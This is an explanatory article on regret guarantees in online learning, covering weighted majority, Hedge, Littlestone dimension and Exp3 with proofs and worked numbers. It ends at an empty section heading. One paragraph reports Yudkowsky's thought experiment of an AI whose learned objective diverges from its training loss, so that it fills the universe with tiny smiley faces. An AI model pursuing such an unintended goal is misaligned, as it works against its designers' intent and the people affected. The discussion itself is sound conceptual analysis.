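# Regret guarantees in adversarial online learning and where they place the adversary

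## What is a regret guarantee?

Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies algorithms that make a decision, see how it turned out, and then decide again, over many rounds. Spam filters face this kind of problem, and so do investors who rebalance a portfolio every day. The field's central results are regret guarantees. A regret guarantee is a proof that an algorithm will do almost as well as the best member of a fixed set of strategies, whatever data arrive, even if an opponent chooses the data to make the algorithm fail.

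The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) traces the idea of regret to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word because it seemed to him "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to games that the same players repeat many times, and gave a randomized algorithm whose average regret approaches zero as the game is repeated.

### The protocol

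Two parties take part. The learner is the algorithm that makes a choice in each round. The environment is everything that produces the inputs and losses the learner meets. In the simplest version, each round goes like this:

1. The learner chooses one of $N$ experts to follow.
2. The environment reveals a loss for every expert, a number between 0 and 1 that says how bad that expert's advice was in this round.
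3. The learner pays the loss of the expert it followed, updates, and moves on to the next round.

An expert can be a weather model, a colleague, or a rule such as "always buy", and need not be skilled or honest. The learner is measured against a fixed set of these experts, called the comparison class. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes the game as a table of losses, with one row per expert and one column per round. Someone fills in the table before play begins and hides it from the learner. The losses may come from coin tosses, the stock market or an enemy.

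Write $a_t$ for the expert the learner follows in round $t$, and $\ell_t(i)$ for the loss of expert $i$ in that round. After $T$ rounds the learner's regret is

$$R_T = \big(\ell_1(a_1) + \dots + \ell_T(a_T)\big) - \min_i \big(\ell_1(i) + \dots + \ell_T(i)\big).$$

The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss of the best single expert, chosen after all the losses are known.

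Suppose the experts are two weather forecasters, A and B, who each say whether it will rain tomorrow. A wrong forecast has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The learner follows whichever forecaster has the smaller total loss so far, and follows A when they are tied.

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner follows | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
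| 3 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | A (tie) | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | | 3 |

Forecaster A did best, with a total loss of 2. The learner's total loss was 3, so its regret was $R_6 = 3 - 2 = 1$, or one sixth per round.

In every round of this table, at least one expert was right, so a learner that happened to follow B, B, A, A, A, B would have had a loss of 0. Its regret would have been −2, because regret compares the learner with the best single expert followed from start to finish. Theorists have also studied harder benchmarks that can switch between experts.

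### When regret counts as small

A regret guarantee is an upper bound on regret that holds for every table of losses the environment could have filled in, rather than for a single six-round example. Its usefulness depends on how the bound grows with $T$. Since each loss lies between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed $T$, so a bound proportional to $T$ tells us almost nothing. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) calls such bounds "trivial". The useful property is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret $R_T/T$ goes to zero. Orabona calls a learner with this property "no-regret", a slightly misleading name, since total regret may keep growing forever.

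Sublinear regret is achievable. Blum and Mansour, in a chapter on regret, describe algorithms whose total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most $O(\sqrt{T \log N})$. Kasy (2025), in *Adversarial online learning*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, gives a version with an explicit constant:

$$R_T \le \sqrt{2T \ln N}.$$

The bound applies to a learner that averages its experts' predictions, under a convex loss between 0 and 1. Convex means that the loss of a blend of two predictions is never more than the same blend of their losses. With two experts and six rounds, the bound is about 2.9, nearly half the largest possible total loss. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, it is about 118, or 0.012 per round.

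The simple rule in the weather table has no such guarantee, as an example in Lugosi's lecture *online learning with structured experts* shows. In each round, the environment assigns a loss of 1 to whichever of two experts the learner follows and 0 to the other. After $n$ rounds, the learner's total loss is $n$. The two experts' losses also sum to $n$, so the better expert's loss is at most $n/2$, and regret is at least $n/2$. An environment that knows a deterministic rule can always do this because it can predict each choice. Learners that must pick one expert can avoid this by picking at random, and the guarantee then applies to their expected loss.

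### Why the benchmark is relative

No learner can guarantee low loss, though such a guarantee would be preferable to one about regret. The environment may assign a loss of 1 to every expert in every round, and then every learner has a total loss of $T$. Even when the losses are fair coin tosses, an example Seldin considers, any algorithm has an expected total loss of $T/2$.

Orabona motivates regret with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary (whatever a theorem allows to act in the worst way for the learner) picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared error. In an easy case, the adversary draws every number from one fixed distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. A learner that knew the distribution would minimize its expected loss by guessing the mean every time, for a total of $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. So it makes sense to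 score a learner by how much its loss exceeds $\sigma^2 T$, which is the same as comparing it with the best constant guess.

If the numbers are arbitrary rather than drawn from a distribution, they have no underlying variance, but they still have a best constant guess in hindsight, which is their average. Orabona proves that guessing the average of all past numbers keeps regret below $4 + 4\ln T$ on every sequence, or about 0.03 per round over 1,000 rounds. By contrast, risk is an absolute measure, the expected loss on a fresh case, and it cannot be defined without a probabilistic model, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

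The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt illustrates the idea with horse racing in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). A bettor who knows nothing about horses sees how everyone else is betting before each race, and afterwards sees which horse won. The bettor cannot guarantee good bets, since the others may know nothing about horses either, but can guarantee to do almost as well overall as the best of them. This holds even if there are a billion other bettors and their results are correlated in complicated ways.

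Steinhardt says this takes "a relatively small number of races". If losses run from 0 to 1 and the bettor can split the stake among the horses, Kasy's bound with $N = 10^9$ allows an average gap to the best adviser of up to 0.64 after 100 races, which is close to useless. The limit falls to 0.064 after 10,000 races and 0.0064 after a million. Even a million races is a small number compared with a billion advisers, because the bound depends on the number of advisers only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand advisers to a billion raises the bound by a factor of about 1.7.

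A large enough comparison class makes the bound useless, even though the bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. Suppose each round offers two options and the class contains every possible sequence of picks. Then $N = 2^T$ and the bound is about $1.18\,T$, but regret can never exceed $T$. Because a learner cannot compete with every strategy, the designer has to choose a class that is small enough to compete with and still contains a strategy worth matching. That choice depends on what the designer believes about the world.

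### The batch guarantee

Much of machine learning theory works differently. In batch learning, an algorithm studies a training set, settles on a prediction rule, and, in Seldin's description, ships the result into the world, where it no longer changes. The guarantee says that the rule's error on new data will be close to its error on the training data. For $M$ candidate rules and $n$ training examples, the probability that any of the rules has a true error at least $\varepsilon$ above its training error is at most

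$$M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and a margin of 3 percentage points, that probability is about 1 in 66,000. So a rule with a 5 percent error rate in training will almost certainly have an error rate below 8 percent afterwards. This limits the rule's absolute error rate, which no regret bound does by itself.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the new data come from that same distribution. Seldin notes that if the training examples depend on one another, training error may approach true error more slowly than the theorem guarantees, or never, and that if the new data come from a different distribution, training error measures the wrong quantity. Deploying the rule can itself change the distribution. A model may predict congestion on a network link quite accurately from past records, but its predictions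 stop being true once operators use them to reroute traffic.

A regret guarantee does not assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution. It describes the cumulative performance of a learner that keeps updating, whereas a batch guarantee describes a single fixed rule. In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi writes that the two theories do not compete. When the data do happen to be independent draws from one distribution, a standard conversion turns a suitable regret guarantee into a batch guarantee.

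### What "for any sequence" promises

The quantifier is meant literally. Kasy writes the goal as

$$\sup_{y_1,\dots,y_T} \frac{R_T}{T} \to 0,$$

where the supremum runs over all possible sequences of outcomes and no probability appears. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, make the order of events explicit. First comes the learner's strategy, then the worst data for that strategy, and the best achievable guarantee is the smallest regret that any strategy can secure under those terms. The promise is thus available in advance. Before the first round, the user of such a learner already knows the largest possible gap after $T$ rounds.

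A regret guarantee bounds only the gap between the learner's loss and the best expert's, so if every expert does badly, the learner may too. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates a sharper theorem for the case where the best expert's total loss is at most $L^*$. The learner's expected total loss is then at most $L^* + O(\sqrt{L^* \log N} + \log N)$, so when one expert is nearly perfect, the excess hardly grows with the number of rounds.

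*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) separates the assumption that the past resembles the future from the formal guarantee, which comes from correcting past mistakes and does not depend on that assumption. One of its examples is a forecaster for a string of zeros and ones that predicts 0 first and then repeats the last bit it saw. On any string of length $T$, the average of its predictions differs from the average of the outcomes by at most $1/T$, which is very nearly the best possible. But a guarantee covers only the score in its theorem and may fail completely for another score. On the string 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, every forecast is wrong, even though the averages still match to within $1/T$. Under a loss that counts wrong forecasts, the forecaster's total loss on this string is $T$, while a constant guess has a loss of about $T/2$, so the forecaster's regret is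 linear in $T$.

Kasy's slides end their discussion of the bound with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day until he wrings its neck, and the question of whether the chicken should take comfort in a regret bound. A simple calculation suggests it should not. Suppose the chicken has two experts, one that predicts food every morning and one that predicts death, and each wrong prediction adds 1 to the loss. After a long life, the first expert has been wrong once and the second has been wrong every day but the last. A chicken that always followed the first expert therefore has zero regret. The loss treats the final morning as one error among hundreds of rounds, and a regret bound can't give that error more weight than the loss does.

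### A different worst case

Writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, is often about a different risk. Training adjusts a system until it scores well on a loss, but the goal the system ends up pursuing, called its learned objective, may differ from the loss and still produce the same behavior throughout training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, gave an example in a comment on Steinhardt's essay. He described an AI that maximizes smiles by making people happy until it becomes capable enough to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces instead. In a regret theorem, the designer knows the learner's rule, and the worst case is taken over the sequences of losses that the environment might produce. The worst case in Yudkowsky's example is taken over the systems that training might produce, even when the training data are entirely ordinary.

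## How can a learner nearly match the best expert on any sequence?

The learner's rule in a regret theorem can usually be stated in a few lines. Most of these rules give every expert a weight, lower that weight after bad advice, and use the weights to choose the next action.

The easiest case is one where experts predict 0 or 1 and one of them is never wrong, though the learner doesn't know which. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of those experts are eliminated, so with $N$ experts the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. Following any single expert that has made no mistakes can be much worse. Wu and colleagues describe a class in which the learner always happens to pick an expert that is about to make its first mistake, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number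 of experts. With 1,000 experts, this rule might make 999 mistakes, while the halving algorithm makes at most 9.

Halving breaks down if even the best expert is sometimes wrong, because it eventually eliminates everybody and has no one left to follow.

### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, fixed this by keeping experts that err and reducing their influence. With $n$ experts, a simple version goes like this:

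1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict whichever outcome has more total weight behind it.
3. When the outcome is known, halve the weight of every expert that was wrong.

If the best expert makes $m$ mistakes, the learner's number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

The proof, which Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives in full, follows the total weight $W$ of all the experts. It starts at $n$. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong outcome, and that part loses half its value. So each mistake removes at least a quarter of $W$, and after $M$ mistakes $W$ is at most $n(3/4)^M$. Meanwhile the best expert still has weight $(1/2)^m$, which can't be more than the total. Therefore

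$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le n\left(\tfrac34\right)^M.$$

Taking logarithms gives $M \le (m + \log_2 n)/\log_2(4/3)$, which is the bound above.

If the best of 16 experts makes 10 mistakes, the bound is $2.41 \times 14$, or about 33.7, so the learner makes at most 33 mistakes, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or a million. The bound holds regardless of where the outcomes come from or whether the experts' errors are related.

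Halving the weights is an arbitrary choice. Littlestone and Warmuth multiply them by any fixed $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and prove that

$$M \le \frac{m\ln(1/\beta) + \ln n}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

A smaller penalty lowers the multiplier on $m$ and raises the one on $\ln n$. With $\beta = 0.9$ the bound is roughly $2.05m + 19.5\ln n$, which is better in a long game where even the best expert errs often, but much worse in the example with 10 mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that if $k$ experts make at most $m$ mistakes each, the bound falls because $\ln(n/k)$ replaces $\ln n$. If the algorithm never lets a weight fall below a small share of the total, it can adapt when the best expert changes, making on the order of $\log n$ extra mistakes per change.

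A voting rule can do slightly better than one that uses exponential penalties. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, assume the learner knows in advance that the best expert will make at most $k$ mistakes. They replace each expert with variants that contradict it up to $k$ times. At least one variant must then be right on every round where the learner errs, so the learner can run the halving algorithm on the variants. For 16 experts and 10 mistakes, their formula limits the learner to 29 mistakes, compared with 33 under exponential penalties.

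### Why the learner tosses a coin

These bounds are too weak for a regret guarantee. Regret is the learner's loss minus the best expert's loss, but these bounds multiply the best expert's loss by 2.41, or by a little over 2 with careful tuning. If the best expert is wrong in 10 percent of rounds, the learner might be wrong in more than 20 percent of them, however many rounds are played.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a multiplier below 2 on the best expert's mistakes, because the argument against following a single expert applies to any deterministic rule, including weighted voting. If one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, an adversary that knows the rule can force $T$ mistakes in $T$ rounds, while the better expert makes at most $T/2$.

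Randomized weighted majority keeps the same weights, but in each round the learner picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its prediction. The benefit is largest when the vote is close. If experts with 51 percent of the weight predict the wrong outcome, weighted majority is certainly wrong, while the randomized learner is wrong with probability 0.51.

The proof again follows the total weight. Let $F_t$ be the fraction of the weight on experts that are wrong in round $t$, which is also the probability that the learner is wrong. If wrong experts lose half their weight, the total shrinks by a factor of $1 - F_t/2$, which is at most $e^{-F_t/2}$. The sum of all the $F_t$ is the expected number of mistakes $\mathbb{E}[M]$, so the final weight is at most $n e^{-\mathbb{E}[M]/2}$. The best expert's weight is still $(1/2)^m$, which gives

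$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le n e^{-\mathbb{E}[M]/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[M] \le 2m\ln 2 + 2\ln n \approx 1.39m + 2\ln n.$$

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, this bound is about 19.4, compared with 33.7 before. A milder penalty now brings the multiplier on $m$ closer to 1. Charikar notes that multiplying the weights by 3/4 instead of 1/2 gives $1.15m + 4\ln n$. This bound is slightly worse when the best expert makes 10 mistakes (22.6 against 19.4), but when it makes 1,000, the bound drops from about 1,392 to about 1,162.

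The coin hides the learner's choice of expert from the adversary, which may know the algorithm, the weights and hence the exact probabilities, but must settle on the outcome before the learner draws an expert. If the adversary could see the draw first, it could again make every prediction wrong. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, trace this observation to a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, and note that theorists therefore usually require the environment to choose each label before the learner's prediction or independently of it. The improvement from 2.41 to 1.39 thus depends on this restriction on the adversary, which Yudkowsky criticized in 2008. The restriction is easy to accept in many applications, since tomorrow's weather, for example, doesn't depend on which forecaster a computer picked. It is harder to accept when an opponent can inspect the machine that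 generates the random numbers.

The guarantee holds on average over the learner's random choices, so an unlucky learner can do worse. A standard inequality for sums of random variables limits how much worse. Over 10,000 rounds, there is at most a 1 percent chance that the number of mistakes exceeds the sum of the round-by-round error probabilities by more than about 152.

### Hedge

Experts often differ by degree instead of being simply right or wrong. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended weighted majority to any losses between 0 and 1. Their learner divides a stake among the experts, much like the bettor at the horse races. The algorithm is called Hedge, or exponential weights. In round $t$ it gives expert $i$ a share $p_t(i)$ of the stake, proportional to the expert's weight $w_t(i)$. After seeing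 the losses it sets

$$w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}.$$

The learning rate $\eta > 0$ controls how strongly the learner reacts to each loss. The learner's loss is the weighted average $\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$. This is the actual loss for a bettor who splits the stake, and the expected loss for a learner that must follow one expert and picks expert $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$.

The proof needs one extra fact, Hoeffding's lemma. For a random quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 and any number $s$, it states that $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{sX}] \le s\,\mathbb{E}[X] + s^2/8$. Let $W_t$ be the total weight at the start of round $t$, with $W_1 = N$. Applying the lemma to the loss of an expert drawn according to $p_t$, with $s = -\eta$, gives

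$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \ln \sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)} \le -\eta\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Now add this up over all $T$ rounds. If $L$ is the learner's total loss, then $\ln W_{T+1} \le \ln N - \eta L + \eta^2 T/8$. If $L^*$ is the best expert's total loss, that expert alone has a final weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so $\ln W_{T+1} \ge -\eta L^*$. Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$,

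$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term $\ln N/\eta$ is the price of starting with no idea which expert is best, and it is large if the learner reacts slowly. The term $\eta T/8$ is the price of reacting too strongly to noise. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and then

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

This bound is half the one in Kasy's slides. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, it is about 186, or under 0.02 per round. The learning rate is then about 0.074, so an expert that suffers the maximum loss in one round loses only about 7 percent of its weight, but after 100 such rounds it has less than a thousandth of its original weight.

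This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$. If $T$ is unknown, the learner can guess it and restart with double the guess whenever the game runs longer. The bounds for the separate stretches form a geometric series, so restarting multiplies the regret bound by at most about 3.4, and the bound still grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

Hedge also achieves the sharper kind of bound that depends on the best expert's total loss. If the learner knows in advance that this loss won't exceed $\tilde L$, Freund and Schapire bound its regret by $\sqrt{2\tilde L\ln N} + \ln N$. With 1,000 experts and $\tilde L = 100$, that is about 44. If the learner knows only that the loss won't exceed 10,000, the bound rises to 379, about twice the bound from Hoeffding's lemma.

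Hedge can also be used to play games. In an example from Freund and Schapire, the experts are the three moves in rock, paper, scissors, and the loss in each round is 1 for a defeat, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a win. Whatever the opponent plays, the three moves have an average loss of 1/2 per round. The best single move therefore has a total loss of at most 500 over 1,000 rounds, and Hedge's expected total loss is at most about 523. This bound holds even if the opponent knows Hedge's probabilities before moving. If the opponent plays rock too often, paper becomes a much better expert and Hedge's loss falls with paper's.

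### Could any learner do better?

Hedge's bound can hardly be improved when the number of experts $N$ and the number of rounds $T$ are both large. Suppose each expert's loss in each round is a separate toss of a fair coin. Every learner then has an expected loss of $T/2$, as the previous example from Seldin showed. Each expert also has an expected loss of $T/2$, but regret compares the learner with the expert that turns out best. An expert's total loss has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$, and the smallest of $N$ such totals is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the average. The learner's expected regret is therefore about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, which is Hedge's bound. For any learner, at least one fixed table of losses must be as bad as the random tables are on average, so no learner can guarantee noticeably less regret.

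For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the expected minimum is about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, rather than the 3.72 in the formula, so the unavoidable regret is about 162, compared with a guarantee of 186. No expert has any skill and the learner made no avoidable mistake, so this regret arises only because the learner couldn't know in advance which expert would be lucky.

Hedge leaves more room for improvement when there are only a few experts. For two experts, Cover had already found the optimal adversary, which tosses a fair coin each round to decide which expert does well. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, worked out the optimal learner, which follows each expert with the probability that that expert would finish ahead if the adversary kept tossing. Its regret is about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or 40 after 10,000 rounds,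 whereas Hedge's bound is 59.

For more experts, Gravin and colleagues proposed an adversary called COMB, which ranks the experts by their score so far and tosses a coin to decide whether those with odd or even ranks gain a point. They conjectured that COMB is nearly optimal in long games for any number of experts, and mathematicians have confirmed this for up to four. *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) solves the equation that describes very long games and finds that the best adversary for five experts instead sets those ranked first and third against the other three. Their follow-up, *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026), proves that for six or more experts no fixed rule based on rank alone is optimal in every position in the game. The optimal adversary for these cases is still unknown. ChatGPT and Claude assisted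 with both proofs, most of which Calder and Drenska also formalized in the proof assistant Lean. Hedge's general guarantee still holds, since the remaining gap involves only constants.

### Infinitely many experts

A bound containing $\ln N$ is useless for an infinite comparison class, and such classes are common. For example, a spam filter might compete with every rule that classifies messages by which side of a line they fall on, and there are infinitely many such lines. In each round of such a problem, the learner sees an input $x_t$, predicts its label, 0 or 1, and then learns the true label. The comparison class $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of functions from inputs to labels.

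Some infinite classes are easy to learn, so the number of functions can't be the right measure of difficulty. Suppose every function in the class assigns 1 to at most one input and 0 to all others. If some function in the class is right throughout, a learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes at most one mistake, because the first 1 identifies that function.

The right measure is the Littlestone dimension. In a tree of inputs, each node is an input with one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1, and the next input may depend on the branch taken. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class gives each input on the path the label of the branch taken. The Littlestone dimension $d$ is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

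Such a tree gives the adversary a strategy. The adversary presents the input at the top, declares a deterministic learner's prediction wrong, moves down the matching branch, and repeats. The learner makes $d$ mistakes, even though some function in the class was right every time. A refined version of halving makes at most $d$ mistakes. It divides the functions still consistent with the data into those that label the new input 0 and those that label it 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the surviving group's dimension is at least one lower than before the split, since two groups of dimension $d$ would together shatter a tree of depth $d + 1$. After $d$ mistakes, the remaining functions agree on every input, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

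When no function in the class is perfect, Ben-David and colleagues reduce the problem to Hedge. They build a finite set of experts, each of which runs the refined halving algorithm but reverses its prediction in up to $d$ chosen rounds. On the inputs that arrive, every function in the class makes the same predictions as one of these experts. There are roughly $T^d$ experts, so $d\ln T$ replaces $\ln N$ and regret is at most about $\sqrt{\tfrac12\,d\,T\ln T}$. They also prove that no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{dT}$. Whether the extra $\sqrt{\ln T}$ factor was necessary remained open until Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that it wasn't. The optimal regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{dT}$, and sublinear regret is possible exactly when $d$ is finite.

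Learning from independent samples depends instead on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines it with the same trees, except that every path must contain the same inputs in the same order. An adversary limited to these trees can't choose its inputs based on earlier answers. The VC dimension is therefore never larger than the Littlestone dimension, but it can be far smaller.

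Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 are the standard example. A threshold function labels $x$ with 1 if $x$ is at least some cutoff $a$, and with 0 otherwise. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger one 0. The cutoff is easy to learn from independent samples. The learner guesses any value between the largest sample labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1, and errs only if a new point lands in that gap. Such a point must be closer to the true cutoff than every sample on its side. At most two of the $n+1$ points, one on each side, can be the closest, and all the points are drawn the same way, so the new point is one of them with probability at most $2/(n+1)$. After 1,000 samples, the expected error rate is at most 0.2 percent.

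An adversary can defeat any learner on the same class. It first presents 1/2. If the learner predicts 1, the true label is 0 and the cutoff must lie to the right, so the next point is 3/4. If the learner predicts 0, the true label is 1 and the next point is 1/4. The adversary continues with the midpoint of the remaining interval, a construction that *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses to prove that the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The learner is wrong in every round, although some threshold is right in every round. Randomizing the predictions doesn't solve the problem. If the adversary chooses the labels with a fair coin before the game begins, every learner makes $T/2$ mistakes on average, while the best threshold still makes none. The difficulty comes from letting the adversary pick the points, since a learner that can choose the order in which to label them needs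 to make only two mistakes.

The impossibility depends on infinite precision, because after 50 rounds the remaining interval is about $10^{-15}$ wide. With only a billion possible cutoffs, the Littlestone dimension is 29. This follows from the halving bound and a lower bound in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) that grows with the logarithm of the number of cutoffs. The adversary can then force a deterministic learner to make 29 mistakes, and a good learner makes no more than that if one cutoff is right in every round.

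Another solution is to stop the adversary from gaining by placing points right next to the boundary. For linear separators, which divide a space with a flat boundary, Ben-David and colleagues count a competitor as wrong whenever a point falls within a margin $\mu$ of its boundary, even on the correct side. For inputs and separators of length at most 1, the corresponding dimension is $1/\mu^2$, regardless of how many features the inputs have. A margin of 0.1, for example, gives a dimension of 100. The learner's guarantee is weaker because the competitor's mistakes now include correct predictions within the margin.

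## What changes with partial feedback or a continuum of choices?

Hedge updates every expert's weight after every round, so it needs every expert's loss, including the losses of experts it didn't follow. Many learners don't get that information. A website that shows a visitor one advertisement can record whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only what the chosen machine pays out. They call the options arms, and the learner competes with the best single arm out of $K$.

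Hedge also chooses from a finite list, whereas the word weights in a spam filter or the shares in a portfolio can vary continuously. Regret guarantees exist for both bandit feedback and continuous choices, but learning from bandit feedback takes more rounds, and the standard guarantee for continuous choices requires convex losses.

### Why a bandit learner must explore

Suppose arm A has a loss of 0.5 in every round, while arm B has a loss of 1 in the first round and 0 in every later round. A learner tries B, then A, and from then on picks whichever arm has the lower average observed loss. It always picks A, and because it never sees B's losses again, it never corrects the mistake. After 10,000 rounds, its total loss is about 5,000, while B's is 1. With full feedback, Hedge would shift most of its weight to B within a modest number of rounds.

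To guarantee sublinear regret, a bandit learner therefore has to keep trying arms that look bad, and it incurs extra loss whenever they really are bad. It also has to randomize, as it does with full feedback. For the bandit results below, Orabona assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes the whole table of losses before the first round.

### Exp3

Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire found a way to run Hedge anyway, by replacing the losses the learner can't see with estimates. They called the algorithm Exp3, for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". In its simplest version, it works like this:

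1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. In each round, set $p_t(i)$ to arm $i$'s share of the total weight, and draw an arm $a_t$ with these probabilities.
3. Observe $\ell_t(a_t)$, the loss of that arm only.
4. Estimate the loss of the chosen arm as $\hat\ell_t(a_t) = \ell_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$, and the loss of every other arm as 0.
5. Multiply each arm's weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(i)}$, as in Hedge.

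Dividing by the probability, a technique known as importance weighting, makes up for the rounds in which the learner sees nothing. Suppose an arm has a loss of 0.6 and the learner picks it with probability 0.2. One time in five the estimate is $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and otherwise it is 0, so on average it is 0.6. In general, given everything that happened before round $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell_t(i)] = p_t(i)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)} + (1-p_t(i))\cdot 0 = \ell_t(i).$$

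The estimate is thus unbiased for every arm, including those the learner didn't pick, but it is noisiest for the arms the learner rarely tries. An arm with probability 0.001 and a loss of 1 gets an estimate of 1,000 in about one round in a thousand.

This noise breaks the proof for Hedge, which relies on losses lying between 0 and 1. In one crude solution, which Orabona works through, the learner picks uniformly at random in a fixed share of rounds, so that no probability gets too small. The resulting bound grows like $T^{3/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 100.

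A more careful proof does better without any forced exploration. Instead of Hoeffding's lemma, it uses the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, which holds for every $x \ge 0$. With $W_t$ again the total weight at the start of round $t$,

$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le -\eta\sum_j p_t(j)\,\hat\ell_t(j) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_j p_t(j)\,\hat\ell_t(j)^2.$$

Adding this up over all rounds and comparing the total with the final weight of any single arm $i$, as in the proof for Hedge, gives

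$$\sum_t\sum_j p_t(j)\,\hat\ell_t(j) - \sum_t\hat\ell_t(i) \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\sum_j p_t(j)\,\hat\ell_t(j)^2.$$

Now take expectations. The probabilities cancel in the first sum, which is just the learner's actual loss, and the second sum has the true loss of arm $i$ as its expectation. So the left side becomes the expected regret against arm $i$. On the right, the squared estimate for arm $j$ is $\ell_t(j)^2/p_t(j)^2$ with probability $p_t(j)$ and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is $\ell_t(j)^2/p_t(j)$, which may be huge, but the proof multiplies it by $p_t(j)$. What remains is $\sum_j \ell_t(j)^2$, which is at most $K$. Therefore

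$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2},$$

and with $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ this is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

Rarely chosen arms have wild estimates, but they also have little weight, and the two effects cancel.

With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round. Hedge's bound with full feedback is about 107. Part of this gap comes from the proofs, since the cruder inequality would double Hedge's bound to 215. The remaining factor of $\sqrt{K}$, about 3.2, reflects how many losses the learner sees per round. With the cruder inequality, 1,000 rounds of full feedback give the same per-round bound as 10,000 rounds of bandit feedback, and the learner sees 10,000 losses in both cases.

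The original version of Exp3 forced a little exploration, but Gilles Stoltz showed in 2005 that this wasn't necessary. When the learner's favorite arm has a positive loss, its weight falls and the other weights stay the same, so the other arms become more likely to be chosen. If the favorite never has a loss, the learner may never try another arm, but then no other arm could be better.

This guarantee holds only on average, like Hedge's for a learner that picks one expert at random, but here individual runs can be much worse. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, call the variance of Exp3's regret "dishearteningly large". A variant called Exp3-IX divides by $p_t(a_t) + \gamma$ instead, for a small positive $\gamma$. This makes the estimates slightly too low on average but stops them from becoming arbitrarily large, and the bound holds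 with high probability.

### The price of seeing one loss

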